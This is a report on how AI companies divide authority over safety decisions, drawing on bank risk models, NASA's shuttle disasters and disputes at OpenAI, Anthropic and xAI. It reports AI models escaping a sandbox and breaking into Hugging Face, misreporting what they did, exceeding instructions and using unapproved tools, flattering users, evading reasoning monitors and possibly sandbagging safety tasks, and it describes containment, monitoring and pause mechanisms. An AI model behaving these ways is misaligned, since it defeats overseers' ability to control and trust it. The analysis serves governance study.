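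Defenders reply that this is a reason to apply the model more strictly. The Commission itself recommended separating the lines properly, giving internal control its own authority and making particular outside directors personally responsible. But this reply lets supporters blame any failure on poor implementation, which makes the model very hard to test.

Arndorfer and Minto (2015), in *The "Four Lines of Defence Model" for Financial Institutions*, add that risk functions often lack the skills to challenge the business, or are so close to it that they come to share its attitudes. They propose adding supervisors and external auditors as a fourth line. Critics think more layers would make the system too complicated. More layers would also do little about the possibility that risk managers see only what the business chooses to show them.

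The three lines model can also give directors false comfort. If they know that three groups are watching a risk, they may ask fewer questions themselves. But the three groups are less independent than they appear if they all rely on the same measurement. After JPMorgan adopted the new VaR model, a risk manager or auditor who only compared VaR with the limit would have found nothing wrong.

### When the risk experts are also the researchers

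These criticisms apply unevenly to a young AI company. Low status may be less of a problem than in a bank, because safety researchers often have the same training as the people building the models and can earn their respect. Commercial pressure is at least as strong, especially where staff in every role own shares in the company.

The hardest problem is finding people with the right expertise. A bank can hire risk managers who learned to value derivatives elsewhere, but far fewer people know how to draw out a new model's dangerous abilities, and many of them work in the teams that build models. Without such people, a laboratory's separate risk team may be unable to challenge anything technical. If the laboratory leaves the checking to its researchers instead, they will often be reviewing their own work or that of close colleagues.

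The IIA's revised model allows one person to hold both roles, which is practical for small companies and minor risks. A laboratory could keep the strictest separation for decisions where self-review is most dangerous. The two bank failures suggest that these should include decisions to change how a risk is measured, particularly when the old measurement has just produced an unwelcome result. The Senate subcommittee recommended that regulators investigate risk models that substantially lower a bank's measured risk, and an AI company could similarly have someone outside the testing team investigate changes that substantially lower its own.

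AI companies change their measurements much more often than banks do, usually for good reasons. For Claude Opus 4.6, for example, Anthropic switched from automated tests to a staff survey. JPMorgan could have run both models on the same portfolio, seen that the figure fell from $132 million to $66 million, and cut the limit to match. A test score can't be converted into the opinions of 16 employees in the same way. A reviewer can still ask who proposed the change, when, and what the old test would have shown.

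## Advice, sign-off and veto: what authority safety teams hold

A reviewer who spots a bad change to a test still needs a way to stop it. JPMorgan's central modelling staff were right about the London Whale portfolio, but they could only argue while the traders kept buying. Whether a safety team can do more than argue depends on its formal authority, which might range from a right to comment to a right to shut down a training run.

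### Five grades of authority

| Authority | What the safety team can do | Who then controls the limit on risk |
|---|---|---|
| To advise | Offer an opinion, whether or not anyone asked for it | The decision-maker alone |
| To be consulted | Give an opinion before the decision, because the decision-maker has to ask | The decision-maker, who can't later claim ignorance |
| To sign off | Withhold an approval that the work needs | Both, since neither can go ahead alone |
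| To veto | Block work that would otherwise go ahead | The decision-maker, but only within what the team will tolerate |
| To stop work in an emergency | Halt the work first and explain afterwards | The team, until someone with the authority restarts the work |

Sign-off and veto differ mainly in what happens if the reviewer does nothing. If a release needs the safety lead's signature, it waits until the safety lead signs. If the safety lead only has a veto, the release goes ahead unless they object in time.

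An engineer who signs off may be certifying that the safeguards passed the tests in the company's policy, which applies a limit that someone else chose. Or the engineer may be agreeing that the remaining risk is acceptable, and so becoming one of its owners. A company that asks for "approval" without saying which it means will find it hard to hold anyone to account later.

Advisers can have more influence than their formal authority suggests. Jamie Dimon said he could raise a risk limit in seconds on his risk managers' recommendation. When a busy executive trusts an adviser that much, the adviser decides most cases in practice. But the executive can stop listening at any time, and the adviser has no remedy.

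Emergency powers are usually temporary. *On OpenAI's Preparedness Framework*, a LessWrong post, proposes that risky deployments should need sign-off from four groups, each of which should also have a "big red button" to halt work until people have had time to consider. Whoever has authority to press the button decides how much risk the company runs for the next few hours, and whoever has authority to restart the work decides after that.

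### OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group

At OpenAI, the chief executive, or someone they choose, accepts the residual risk of a new model and decides whether to release it. The Safety Advisory Group reviews the evidence and makes a recommendation. The *Preparedness Framework* also allows leadership to decide without the group's participation, so the group can't "filibuster" a launch by refusing to finish its review, and it has no guaranteed right to be consulted.

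Leadership also appoints the group's members and chair. Members serve for one year, and leadership can reappoint them. The chair makes any final decisions for the group. Short terms bring in fresh views, but they also make a member who wants reappointment depend on the people whose launches the group reviews.

The group has firmer powers earlier in the process. It approves the threat models, has the final say when it is unclear whether the framework covers a particular model, and judges from test results whether a model has crossed a capability threshold. So although the group only advises on whether to accept a risk, it controls much of how OpenAI measures that risk. OpenAI expects its recommendations to be "as targeted and non-disruptive as possible" while still addressing the danger, so the group has to weigh caution against disruption before leadership does.

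OpenAI keeps a record of the group's decisions and reasoning, and employees can request a summary of the test results and recommendations, with some exceptions for sensitive information. Employees may therefore find out if the chief executive overrules the group. The board can also reverse a decision.

Safety staff have a similar advisory role when OpenAI changes the limit itself. The Safety Advisory Group reviews proposed changes to the *Preparedness Framework* and makes a recommendation, which leadership can reject. The group, several department heads and executive leadership can propose updates to the separate *Frontier Governance Framework*. The legal department oversees the process, and material changes go to a board committee and to the board of OpenAI's Irish subsidiary "for oversight".

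These arrangements date from April 2025 and may change when OpenAI finishes rewriting the *Preparedness Framework*. The company has also reorganized the staff who do the work. After a press report that OpenAI had broken up its Preparedness team, a spokesperson denied this to The Next Web and said the research leads for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and AI self-improvement all reported to the head of safety, Saachi Jain (*OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks*, 2026).

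### Anthropic and Google DeepMind

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer has more power than anyone in OpenAI's advisory group. The officer and the chief executive decide together whether certain safeguards are good enough, and as long as neither can act alone, each can veto the other. The 2025 version of Anthropic's policy also made the officer responsible for approving relevant training and deployment decisions.

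The researchers who run the tests don't have that power. They can report a suspected breach of the policy, and in March 2026 Anthropic published a revised procedure that gives them more ways to do so, including informal inquiries. The procedure helps if someone has broken a rule, but much less if an employee thinks executives followed the rules and still took too much risk.

Anthropic clarified in April 2026 that it remains free to pause development even when its policy doesn't require a pause. This freedom belongs to the company and doesn't give any particular team the right to order a pause. Later that month, Anthropic gave its Long-Term Benefit Trust the power to request an external review of the company's risk reports, and made the choice of reviewers subject to the Trust's approval.

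The February 2025 version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* required a corporate body to review and approve the plan for dealing with any model that reached a warning level. It named three examples: DeepMind's AGI Safety Council, its Responsibility and Safety Council, and a Google council for trust and safety compliance. Approval is a form of sign-off, so on paper these councils had more authority than OpenAI's advisory group.

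Senior executives run these councils, though. In 2025, DeepMind's co-founder Shane Legg led the AGI Safety Council, and the company's chief operating officer co-chaired the Responsibility and Safety Council. A refusal by such a council would be hard to ignore, but it would be closer to executives restraining each other than to a safety team restraining executives. A council also spreads responsibility across its members, so it can be hard to tell who accepted a risk.

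### OpenAI's guidelines for training

In September 2026, OpenAI proposed giving its head of safety much stronger power over training than the advisory group has over releases. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September, argues that companies should have to write structured safety documents before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning, the training stage in which a model learns by trying tasks and receiving scores. Ideally, each document would be a safety case, an evidence-based argument that the risk is acceptable. OpenAI calls this an "aspirational north star" and doubts that a safety case for AI can yet be as rigorous as one for an aircraft or a nuclear plant.

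The fullest account of the details is by 卜, in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, a Chinese news report. The safety case has to cover three kinds of protection:

- Alignment training should reduce the chance that the model learns bad behaviour. Staff and automated tools review the data, and AI agents look for faulty tasks that let a model earn a high score by cheating. The team also checks whether the model recognises tests and behaves differently in them.
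- Containment should keep the model inside its sandbox, a closed computing environment. Testers keep attacking the sandbox to find weaknesses, and the company stores tamper-proof records of what its agents do.
- Monitoring should catch known kinds of misbehaviour. Each priority alert has a deadline, and if nobody acknowledges the alert in time, the run pauses automatically.

Once the case is ready, someone else writes a dissenting report, looking for flaws in the argument and assessing the risk separately. The training team has to respond to it. The wording leaves it unclear whether the dissenter must come from a different team. This matters because a colleague on the same training run has the same deadline and probably many of the same assumptions.

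The case then goes to the head of research or a research vice-president, the head of safety and the chief scientist, each of whom can veto the run. Internal oversight bodies, such as the board's Safety and Security Committee, can see the case, and auditors get enough access to check its claims. The company should also have a plan to immediately pause every affected run if a discovery, such as a sandbox vulnerability, undermines the case.

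The senior leaders responsible for a run are accountable for its safety case and incident response, and the company includes both in their performance reviews. 凤凰网's *OpenAI提出前沿AI训练安全指导原则* (2026), another Chinese report, adds that staff should be able to trace easily where a misaligned model's output went. If such a model has written training data or graded another model's work, the company may have to remove the misaligned model's influence.

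After a serious incident, researchers should run experiments to find out how the behaviour arose, and employees can ask for the original records and samples of the model's output. OpenAI would notify affected outsiders as soon as possible and publish its findings when the investigation ends.

OpenAI said that it was already putting these practices in place and expected to keep revising them. If it adopts them in full, its head of safety will be able to block a training run, but its Safety Advisory Group still won't be able to block a release. This makes some sense because a dangerous model can do damage before a company decides to release it, as the break-in at Hugging Face showed. But the head of safety would have no veto over the release itself, when commercial pressure is usually greatest.

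The automatic pause is perhaps the most useful part, because the run stops if a tired or absent reviewer fails to respond, whereas under an ordinary veto it would continue. The rule still leaves room for implicit risk decisions. Someone has to choose which alerts count as high priority and how long staff have to respond, and an engineer can acknowledge an alert without properly investigating it.

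OpenAI later described more of its mechanisms for stopping work in *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November. Training takes place without an internet connection, and work stops automatically if monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet anyway, according to the Japanese report *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (日本時事新聞, 2026). Research systems stop a model's output within 35 seconds of an instruction. A switch that fast is valuable in an emergency, as long as the person on duty may use it without first consulting an executive.

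### How several vetoes combine

Suppose that three people must review a training run, and that each has a private view of how high a chance of a serious incident is too high. One refuses above 2%, another above 1% and another above 0.1%. If the estimated risk is 0.5%, two of them are content but the strictest reviewer blocks the run. Only runs at or below 0.1% go ahead:

effective limit = min(2%, 1%, 0.1%) = 0.1%

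A veto can tighten the company's written tolerance but never loosen it, because the effective limit is the lower of the written tolerance and the strictest reviewer's limit. If the strictest reviewer allows 0.1% and the written tolerance is 0.5%, the effective limit is 0.1%. If the written tolerance is 0.05%, that is the effective limit, and the reviewers make no difference.

A safety lead with a veto can't impose more risk on anyone than the company had already agreed to, which partly answers the objection that safety staff have no mandate to decide how much danger the public should bear. The lead can still deprive people of a useful model, which is a real loss, but that is a different kind of power from exposing them to danger.

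The effective limit also depends heavily on appointments. The leading developers' frameworks don't state an acceptable probability of catastrophe, so the calculation may not include a written limit. In that case, if the strictest reviewer leaves and the successor refuses only above 2%, the effective limit rises from 0.1% to 1%. Whoever chose the successor has made the company ten times more tolerant of risk without changing its written policy.

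All of this assumes that the reviewers see the same correct estimate. Suppose instead that each has a 10% chance of overestimating the risk of a safe run and blocking it, and a 20% chance of missing the danger in an unsafe one. If their mistakes are independent, extra reviewers have these effects:

| Reviewers with a veto | Chance that a safe run is blocked | Chance that an unsafe run goes ahead |
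|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 20% |
| 3 | 27% | 0.8% |
| 5 | 41% | 0.03% |

One mistaken estimate is enough to block a run, so a company with five vetoes would lose a lot of good work. How much safety it would gain depends on how independent the reviewers are. If all five rely on the same faulty test, an unsafe run still has about a 20% chance of going ahead.

OpenAI made this kind of shared mistake in the summer of 2026. It wasn't monitoring the model that broke into Hugging Face because it had underestimated what the model could do, as its chief scientist Jakub Pachocki explained in Constantin's report. The new guidelines give the chief scientist, among others, a veto, but he could hardly have used one against a danger he didn't expect. A good dissenting report would probably have helped more than another veto, because its author would have had to look for errors in the estimate.

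Pressure weakens vetoes in a different way. Using one may mean delaying a launch that hundreds of colleagues have worked on and defending the delay to the chief executive. Suppose reviewers find this so unpleasant that each refuses only when the risk exceeds ten times what they privately think acceptable. The three limits become 20%, 10% and 1%, and the effective limit rises from 0.1% to 1%, even though everyone still has a formal veto.

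Performance reviews that hold research leaders accountable for incidents might reduce that pressure, because those leaders would have more reason to support a cautious colleague. But they would also have a reason to keep incidents out of the records, and they may care more about a missed launch date if the review counts that too.

### NASA and the shuttle disasters

NASA's experience is the fullest test of these arrangements, because investigators examined its decisions in detail after two fatal accidents and the agency changed its structure after each one.

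On the evening of 27 January 1986, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the space shuttle's booster rockets, recommended against launching *Challenger* the next morning. They feared that the rubber O-rings sealing the boosters' joints would not work properly in the unusually cold weather forecast. They advised against any launch below 53°F, the temperature of the O-rings on the coldest previous flight. NASA's booster managers objected strongly. Thiokol asked for a break in the conference call, during which a senior executive told the vice-president of engineering to "take off your engineering hat and put on your management hat". The company's managers then reversed the recommendation without polling the engineers. The shuttle broke apart 73 seconds after launch, and all seven crew members died.

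*On OpenAI's Preparedness Framework* argues that a sign-off rule would have prevented the Challenger launch, since the engineers could advise but had no veto. This is probably right about the engineers, but their company, Thiokol, already had something close to a veto. One of the NASA managers on the call said he was appalled by Thiokol's recommendation not to launch but would not launch against it. Executives controlled Thiokol's answer, however, and they gave way to NASA, an important customer, within about half an hour. Giving the vice-president of engineering a personal veto might not have helped, because he was one of the managers who changed their minds.

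The burden of proof had also shifted. Roger Boisjoly, one of the engineers, later testified that the engineers felt they had to prove the launch was unsafe, when normally they had to show it was safe. They had too little data from cold flights to prove either.

The presidential commission that investigated the accident found problems that had begun well before that evening. NASA had formally restricted launches because of earlier damage to the O-rings, but a manager had waived the restriction for six flights in a row. Each waiver accepted more risk than the written rule allowed. The most senior officials responsible for the launch did not know about this history or the engineers' objection.

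NASA responded by creating a safety office at its headquarters, whose head reported directly to the Administrator. But the office had little control, and safety staff at the centres that did the work still depended on the shuttle programme for much of their funding.

On 1 February 2003, *Columbia* broke up on its return to Earth, killing another crew of seven. A piece of insulating foam had hit its left wing during launch. Engineers had asked for images of the wing while the shuttle was in orbit, but managers turned the requests down. The *Columbia* Accident Investigation Board found that engineers were again required to prove that the situation was unsafe. It also found that NASA had granted more than 3,000 waivers for parts whose failure could destroy the shuttle, and that over a third of those waivers had gone ten years without review.

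The board recommended an independent technical authority that would own the shuttle's technical requirements and be the only body able to grant waivers. It would also decide which events counted as anomalies and independently verify that the shuttle was ready to launch. Headquarters would fund it directly, and it would have no responsibility for cost or schedule.

The *Columbia* board's scheme goes further than a veto over individual launches. Programme managers could still choose how to meet a requirement but could no longer relax it, so the technical authority would control the risk tolerance as well as apply it. Anthropic's change to its insider rule shortly before a release was in effect a general waiver. Under the board's scheme, that decision would have gone to a body with no stake in the release date.

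NASA first made its chief engineer the independent technical authority and gave senior specialists personal responsibility for the requirements in their fields. An outside task group accepted NASA's plan in 2005. Under a new Administrator, NASA soon replaced this arrangement with a broader system of separate authorities for engineering, safety and health. These authorities work largely through NASA's centres, and their funding doesn't come from the programmes they check.

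NASA's rules now divide responsibility for accepting a serious risk among several people. The technical authorities must agree, on the technical merits, that the risk is acceptable. The programme manager must formally accept it. If the risk is to human life, the people who will face it, or their representative, must consent. An AI company could copy the first two steps fairly easily, but it has no obvious way to obtain this consent because it doesn't know most of the people its model might harm.

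In 2006, under the new system, NASA's chief engineer and its head of safety both recommended against launching the shuttle *Discovery* until engineers had redesigned another part of the fuel tank that could shed foam. The Administrator, Michael Griffin, decided to launch anyway. Neither official appealed, because the crew could shelter on the International Space Station if foam damaged the shuttle. The flight went well, but a single success is very weak evidence that the risk was acceptable. Unlike in 1986, the decision-maker had heard the objections and openly accepted the risk.

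NASA's technical authorities don't have an absolute veto. A dispute can go up to the Administrator, and a programme manager may sometimes proceed at risk while waiting for a decision, after informing the next level of management.

Keeping the authorities independent has been difficult too. In 2017, the US Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, found that some officials in NASA's programme for a new Moon rocket and crew capsule held both technical authority and programme responsibilities. These officials might therefore have to judge the safety of decisions that affected their own budgets and schedules. The auditors recommended ending these dual roles. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer has had a similar dual role.

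## Disputes over safety teams' authority at AI companies

In most of the known disputes at AI companies, safety staff could advise but had no formal power to block a decision. The evidence comes mostly from resignation posts, unnamed employees talking to journalists, and the companies' own statements. NASA's disputes are better documented because official investigators could question the people involved.

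### Superalignment and its computing power

In July 2023, OpenAI set up a team called Superalignment to work out how people could control AI systems much smarter than themselves. Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, and the researcher Jan Leike led the team. OpenAI promised it 20% of the computing power the company had secured by that date, over four years. The promise didn't limit how much risk OpenAI could take, but a safety team that can't run experiments has little evidence with which to challenge a launch plan.

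The promise was also less exact than it looked. Suppose OpenAI had 100 units of computing power in 2023 and doubled its supply every year. If the team had permanent use of 20 units, its share would fall to 2.5% after three years. If the 20 units were instead a total to use over four years, the team would average only 5 units a year.

OpenAI's leadership controlled the team's allocation of computing power. Leike resigned in May 2024, just after Sutskever, who had voted to remove Sam Altman as chief executive the year before. Leike wrote on X that his team had sometimes struggled to get computing power and that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Fortune reported that month, citing about half a dozen people, that the team had never received close to its 20% allocation and that leadership had repeatedly turned down its requests. Altman agreed that the company had a lot more to do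 and said it was committed to doing it. OpenAI broke up the team and moved its work into other research groups, and Leike joined Anthropic.

Leike's account is better evidence than most because it is first-hand and signed. But he gave no figures, and Fortune didn't name its sources for the claim about the 20%.

### A week to test GPT-4o

OpenAI launched its GPT-4o model in May 2024 under the first version of its *Preparedness Framework*, which allowed a release only if the remaining risk was "medium" or lower in each category that the company tracked. Leadership made release decisions with advice from safety staff. The framework didn't specify how long the tests should take.

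The Washington Post reported two months later that OpenAI had given testers about a week because it had already fixed the launch date. One employee complained that the company had planned the launch party before it knew whether the model was safe. A member of the Preparedness team said that the tests had been sufficient but that the schedule was a poor way to do them. OpenAI said that it hadn't cut corners but recognised that the launch had been stressful for its teams.

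In August, OpenAI published detailed safety results that rated GPT-4o medium risk because of its ability to persuade people. This rating was within the limit. In September, the Wall Street Journal reported, citing people familiar with the project, that a later analysis had found the model exceeded OpenAI's internal standard for persuasion. Outsiders can't tell which assessment was better. Whoever chose the launch date also determined how much evidence the testers could collect, and so implicitly made a decision about risk without changing the framework.

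### The update that flattered its users

In April 2025, OpenAI prepared an update to GPT-4o that was meant to improve the model's personality. The company's guidelines for model behaviour included not flattering users, but none of the tests required for a launch measured flattery. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but the model did well on automated tests, and users in a trial preferred the new version.

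OpenAI released the update on 25 April. Users soon posted examples of the model praising terrible ideas, and the company began withdrawing the update on 28 April. In May, OpenAI said it had been wrong to give more weight to users' approval than to testers' doubts. It promised to treat problems such as deception and unreliability as reasons to block a launch, even when the only evidence was a tester's judgment.

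The company's account is fairly credible because it admits a mistake, but it doesn't name the people who made the decision. The testers were specialists in model behaviour, not a safety team with a defined role in the release. Their warning had no figures to support it and conflicted with quantitative evidence. Any company that requires measurable proof of danger before it delays a launch will tend to overrule such testers, even when they are right.

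### Conflict over safeguards at xAI

xAI's written limits covered help with weapons and a model's tendency to lie. Its usage policy also banned pornographic depictions of real people, but a ban on users doesn't determine which images the software will refuse to make. In late December 2025 and January 2026, people used xAI's Grok model to make large numbers of sexualised images of real women, and some of children.

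CNN reported in January that Elon Musk had told xAI staff at a meeting that he was unhappy about restrictions on Grok's image generator. Around the same time, three safety staff, including the head of product safety, announced that they were leaving, without publicly giving reasons. In February, former employees told The Verge that safety was a "dead org" at xAI and that Musk wanted the model to be "more unhinged" because he saw safety as a form of censorship.

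Musk replied that safety was everyone's job and didn't need a separate department. The three lines model also gives product teams responsibility for risk, but xAI seems to have had very few people whose job was to challenge those teams. The company restricted the image generator in January in response to public anger and regulators, and no one has described an internal veto.

The departures are documented, but the reasons for them come from unnamed former staff or are inferred from the timing. These reports are reasonably consistent with Musk's public dislike of restrictions, but they don't show which safeguards the safety staff asked for or whether Musk personally refused them.

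### Anthropic's 2026 rewrite

In February 2026, Anthropic replaced its written promise to pause with a standard that takes competitors into account. The board had to approve the change, but safety staff below the Responsible Scaling Officer had no formal power to stop it.

Mrinank Sharma resigned about two weeks before the policy change. He had led Anthropic's research on safeguards, including the work on misuse filters described in *Constitutional Classifiers*. In a public letter, he wrote that the world was in peril and that he had repeatedly seen how hard it is to let values govern actions. The letter didn't mention the policy, so it is weak evidence of a dispute over the change, although many readers connected the two because of the dates.

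One critic outside Anthropic said that employees had told him more than a dozen times that the policy was a binding commitment, and other outside critics said that people had made career decisions because of it. Holden Karnofsky, an Anthropic employee who defended the change to the policy, answered that he had always expected a new kind of policy to change dramatically. He thought there was probably some truth in the complaints but had seen few details of who had promised what. He also argued that political support for slowing AI was much weaker than he had hoped.

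Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, likewise defended the change in an interview with TIME, repeating Anthropic's argument about competitors. So the best-documented supporters of the rewrite included people responsible for safety. The case is more a disagreement about what the company had promised than a defeat of safety staff by executives. Employees who had accepted their jobs partly because of the old limit had no say over the new one.

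Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) reports that some of Anthropic's investors wanted its chief executive, Dario Amodei, to tone down his warnings about AI, while another investor thought the warnings were credible.

### OpenAI's training pause

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI stopped several kinds of work because of safety concerns. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) describes this as the first time the company had paused any part of AI development for that reason. OpenAI described at least four stoppages, each with its own condition for restarting, though press reports often refer to a single pause.

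| Work that stopped | Reason | Condition for restarting |
|---|---|---|
| Research runs in which frontier models could execute code or use tools with internet access | The break-in at Hugging Face | Staff checked each kind of work and added controls where necessary |
| Reinforcement learning on the latest models intended for release | Safeguards had to keep up with the models' abilities | Two weeks of strengthening and attacking the research environments, with wider monitoring |
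| Work with Astra that fell short of new security rules | Astra might have reached the Critical threshold | The work met the new rules |
| The largest planned run of reinforcement learning | OpenAI wanted more evidence of alignment | Smaller runs and tests supplied that evidence |

Only the restriction on Astra follows clearly from a published limit, the Critical threshold in the *Preparedness Framework*. After a few days of tests, OpenAI concluded on the night of 6 August that it couldn't rule out this level of capability, and it announced the restriction the next day. According to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026), the company said its framework required it to slow Astra's development until the right safeguards were in place.

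The two-week training pause is harder to explain this way. OpenAI announced it on 18 August, apparently after it had ended. If so, the pause began by 4 August, before OpenAI reached its formal conclusion about Astra, so that conclusion can't have triggered it. Early signs of Astra's abilities may still have contributed to the decision. For the largest run, OpenAI said it needed a broader approach than the existing framework, so the staff deciding when to restart that run had no complete published standard to follow.

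OpenAI's explanation of its motives was not entirely consistent. It told reporters that the new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically", as Fortune noted, but its statement that day listed the break-in first of two developments that had made the work more urgent. The headline summary of *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) also linked the pause to an unreleased model that had escaped its sandbox.

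OpenAI hasn't made clear who ordered the two-week pause, and its statement uses "we" throughout. The Safety Advisory Group may have recommended the pause, or executives may have acted without waiting for its advice. The public record therefore supports the claim that safety concerns prevailed, but not that safety staff demanded the pause and got it.

OpenAI said the new security requirements had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research", and a significant number of Astra workloads were still waiting in mid-August. The company moved safety and alignment work to the new environments first. This was sensible, because a pause that also stops safety research can leave a company no better prepared to resume.

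OpenAI's competitors did not pause. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that Anthropic said its own safeguards prevented the kind of misbehaviour that might require a pause. OpenAI restarted a large run on 28 August under its new requirements and released GPT-6 Astra in September.

The argument inside OpenAI continued. *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026) describes a September staff meeting at which Altman discussed a voluntary pause coordinated with rival companies. By then, some employees had resigned and former researchers had issued widely shared warnings. A joint pause would reduce the competitive disadvantage of stopping, but it would give each company's safety team less say in the decision.

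### The decision not to release GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI had planned to launch GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026, weeks after GPT-6 Astra. The newer model was better at writing and at finishing difficult tasks without help. On 28 September, the company confirmed that it would not release the newer model. Zeff (2026) reports in *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns* that researchers had raised the safety concerns behind the decision during internal testing.

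Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, explained that the model wasn't reliable enough to release safely. She said that, compared with its predecessor, it was less honest with users about what it had and hadn't done and more likely to exceed its instructions. It would continue with a task without asking for permission, and it sometimes used outside tools and services even when doing so might be unsafe. *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026) quotes her as saying that development should be safe whether a model is inside the company or with users.

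These flaws matter more in a model that works alone. A user can at least check a chatbot's false answer, but when an agent deletes the wrong files and reports that the job went well, people lose the warning that would have led them to look.

OpenAI did not announce the scores, the pass mark or the name of the person who made the final decision. Jain's public role suggests she had considerable influence, but leadership makes release decisions, and the veto OpenAI proposed that day for her post covers only training runs. It is also unclear from Zeff's account whether any executive wanted to launch the model. If everyone agreed once they saw the results, the case shows that the testing worked but gives little evidence of what would happen in a dispute.

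The *Preparedness Framework* doesn't clearly identify the standard the model failed either, because its capability thresholds concern dangers such as biological weapons and cyberattacks. OpenAI's promise after the flattery episode, to treat deception and unreliability as reasons to block a launch, is a closer match. If the decision was based on that promise, a failure in 2025 had strengthened testers' position in 2026. But OpenAI hasn't said so, and on the day it shelved the model, it was still working on a framework to codify its new training practices.

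Jain's comparison with the previous model raises another difficulty. Suppose, using invented figures, that GPT-6 Astra misreported its actions in 2% of long tasks and GPT-6.1 Astra did so in 4%. A rule that each model must be at least as honest as the last would block the new one and give safety staff a clear, easily defended reason to object. But it would not show that 2% was acceptable. If people gave the model three times as many tasks, the number of false reports would triple even though the rate stayed the same.

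Not everyone at OpenAI was comfortable with that baseline. OpenAI's *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model was less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to violate safety and security restrictions. OpenAI also found that Astra-class models could evade monitoring of their written reasoning, largely in tests that instructed them to try. The newsletter Transformer quotes Marcus Williams, who works on monitoring at OpenAI, as saying he was "very worried" that the model was deliberately doing badly on safety tasks it disliked. OpenAI acknowledged that it probably could not catch a model that secretly underperformed.

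Outside experts mostly welcomed the decision but wanted more information about it. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to news that Open AI has halted roll out*, Fazl Barez, who leads the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, called for a way to determine how companies make such choices and for independent oversight of them. Andrea Baronchelli, who studies complex systems at City St George's, University of London, compared the model to a car whose brakes sometimes fail, and said the published information didn't show how likely this model was to cause harm.

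OpenAI may have faced less commercial pressure than usual when it cancelled the model. It had just launched GPT-6 Astra and expected its future models to be more capable than the cancelled one, and it released GPT-6.2 Astra in November. Cancelling a model that will soon be out of date is much easier than cancelling the only product that can match a competitor's, so the decision is encouraging but not a severe test of the safety team's authority.

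### Doubts about models that remain inside the companies

By November 2026, some employees at OpenAI and Anthropic doubted that their companies could safely release their most powerful models at all. Mills (2026) reports this in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, based on more than two dozen sources familiar with the internal debates. The sources said the models had been difficult or impossible to contain in some internal tests. They also said the most advanced ones sometimes hid their reasoning or wrote a misleading version of it for the people monitoring them.

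The employees disagreed about what to do. Some thought researchers could fix the problems, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models. Another suggestion was to keep the best models inside the companies and sell products built with their help. Several employees said executives had lost touch with how serious the risks were, and people with direct knowledge of the models feared executives would put profit first.

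An OpenAI spokesperson pointed to new safety requirements that could slow releases. Anthropic replied that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that its responsibility begins in training. It said it might slow down or hold models back even if that hurt the company, and that it had delayed the start of a recent model's training to do more work on security.

In its reply, Anthropic identifies a weakness in the plan to keep models internal. Internal use can grow one project at a time without anyone having to accept the total risk, whereas a release at least forces a company to make a recorded decision and lets outsiders examine the product.

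The report is good evidence that many people share the concern and have discussed it with a journalist. It doesn't establish what share of employees agree, because unhappy staff are more likely to talk. Readers also can't check the sources' jobs or the tests they described. The conflict it describes is not simply between staff and management, since Anthropic's alignment lead wrote publicly in September that development was quickly becoming too fast to keep safe, quoting an essay by the company's chief executive.

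### Which disputes become public

These cases are a poor guide to how often safety teams prevail. When an engineer asks for another week of tests and a manager agrees, the press rarely reports it. Suppose safety staff raise 100 objections in a year and executives accept 90. If one acceptance and five refusals become public, outsiders will see executives refuse five objections out of six.

Public accounts can also understate how often safety staff are defeated. Employees may stay quiet about defeats because they want to keep their jobs, their influence or their shares. Until May 2024, OpenAI's exit agreements threatened departing staff with the loss of vested equity if they criticised the company. If an employee drops an objection because it seems hopeless, there is no dispute to report. Companies also have good reason to publicise a cautious decision.

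The cases are more useful for showing how disputes are decided. There is no public evidence that a safety team used a formal veto in any of them. When a company chose the more cautious option, its leaders accepted that choice. In the table, "not publicly known" covers both quiet agreement and arguments that nobody has described.

| Case | Was the limit or promise written down? | Did safety staff hold a formal power? | Did they prevail? |
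|---|---|---|---|
| Superalignment, 2023–2024 | Yes, as a share of computing power, but open to interpretation | No control over the allocation | No, according to Leike and unnamed sources |
| GPT-4o testing, 2024 | Yes for risk, no for testing time | Advice only | Not on the schedule |
| GPT-4o update, 2025 | A rule against flattery, but no launch test for it | Testers had no veto | Not before the launch; OpenAI withdrew the update days later |
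| xAI, early 2026 | Yes for some dangers; sexualised images came under a usage policy | No known veto | Apparently not, according to former staff |
| Anthropic's policy rewrite, 2026 | Yes, and the company changed it | The Responsible Scaling Officer could propose changes; other staff had no veto | No clear split between safety staff and leaders |
| OpenAI's stoppages, summer 2026 | Clearly for Astra, only partly for the rest | Advice on safeguards | Safety concerns did; the role of safety staff is not publicly known |
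| GPT-6.1 Astra, September 2026 | A general promise to block deceptive models, but no published pass mark | No known veto over the release | Yes, although any opposition is not publicly known |
| Unreleased models, November 2026 | Only in part | Differs between the two companies | Unresolved |

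## What boards can decide and what they can see

A board of directors can overrule or replace a chief executive, which no safety team can do. Yet boards hardly appear in the public accounts of disputes at AI companies. OpenAI, for example, hasn't explained what part, if any, its board played in the training pause or the decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra.

### The standard account in finance

Bank regulators have described in some detail what a board should do about risk. The Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulation for the G20 countries, gives the standard account in its *Principles for An Effective Risk Appetite Framework* (2013), written mainly for banks whose failure could bring down others.

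The bank's chief executive, chief risk officer and chief financial officer draft a statement of how much risk of each kind the bank will take, and the board approves it. The same three executives turn the statement into limits for each part of the business. The chief risk officer monitors those limits and promptly tells the board about any serious breach. Internal auditors or outsiders check that the arrangement works.

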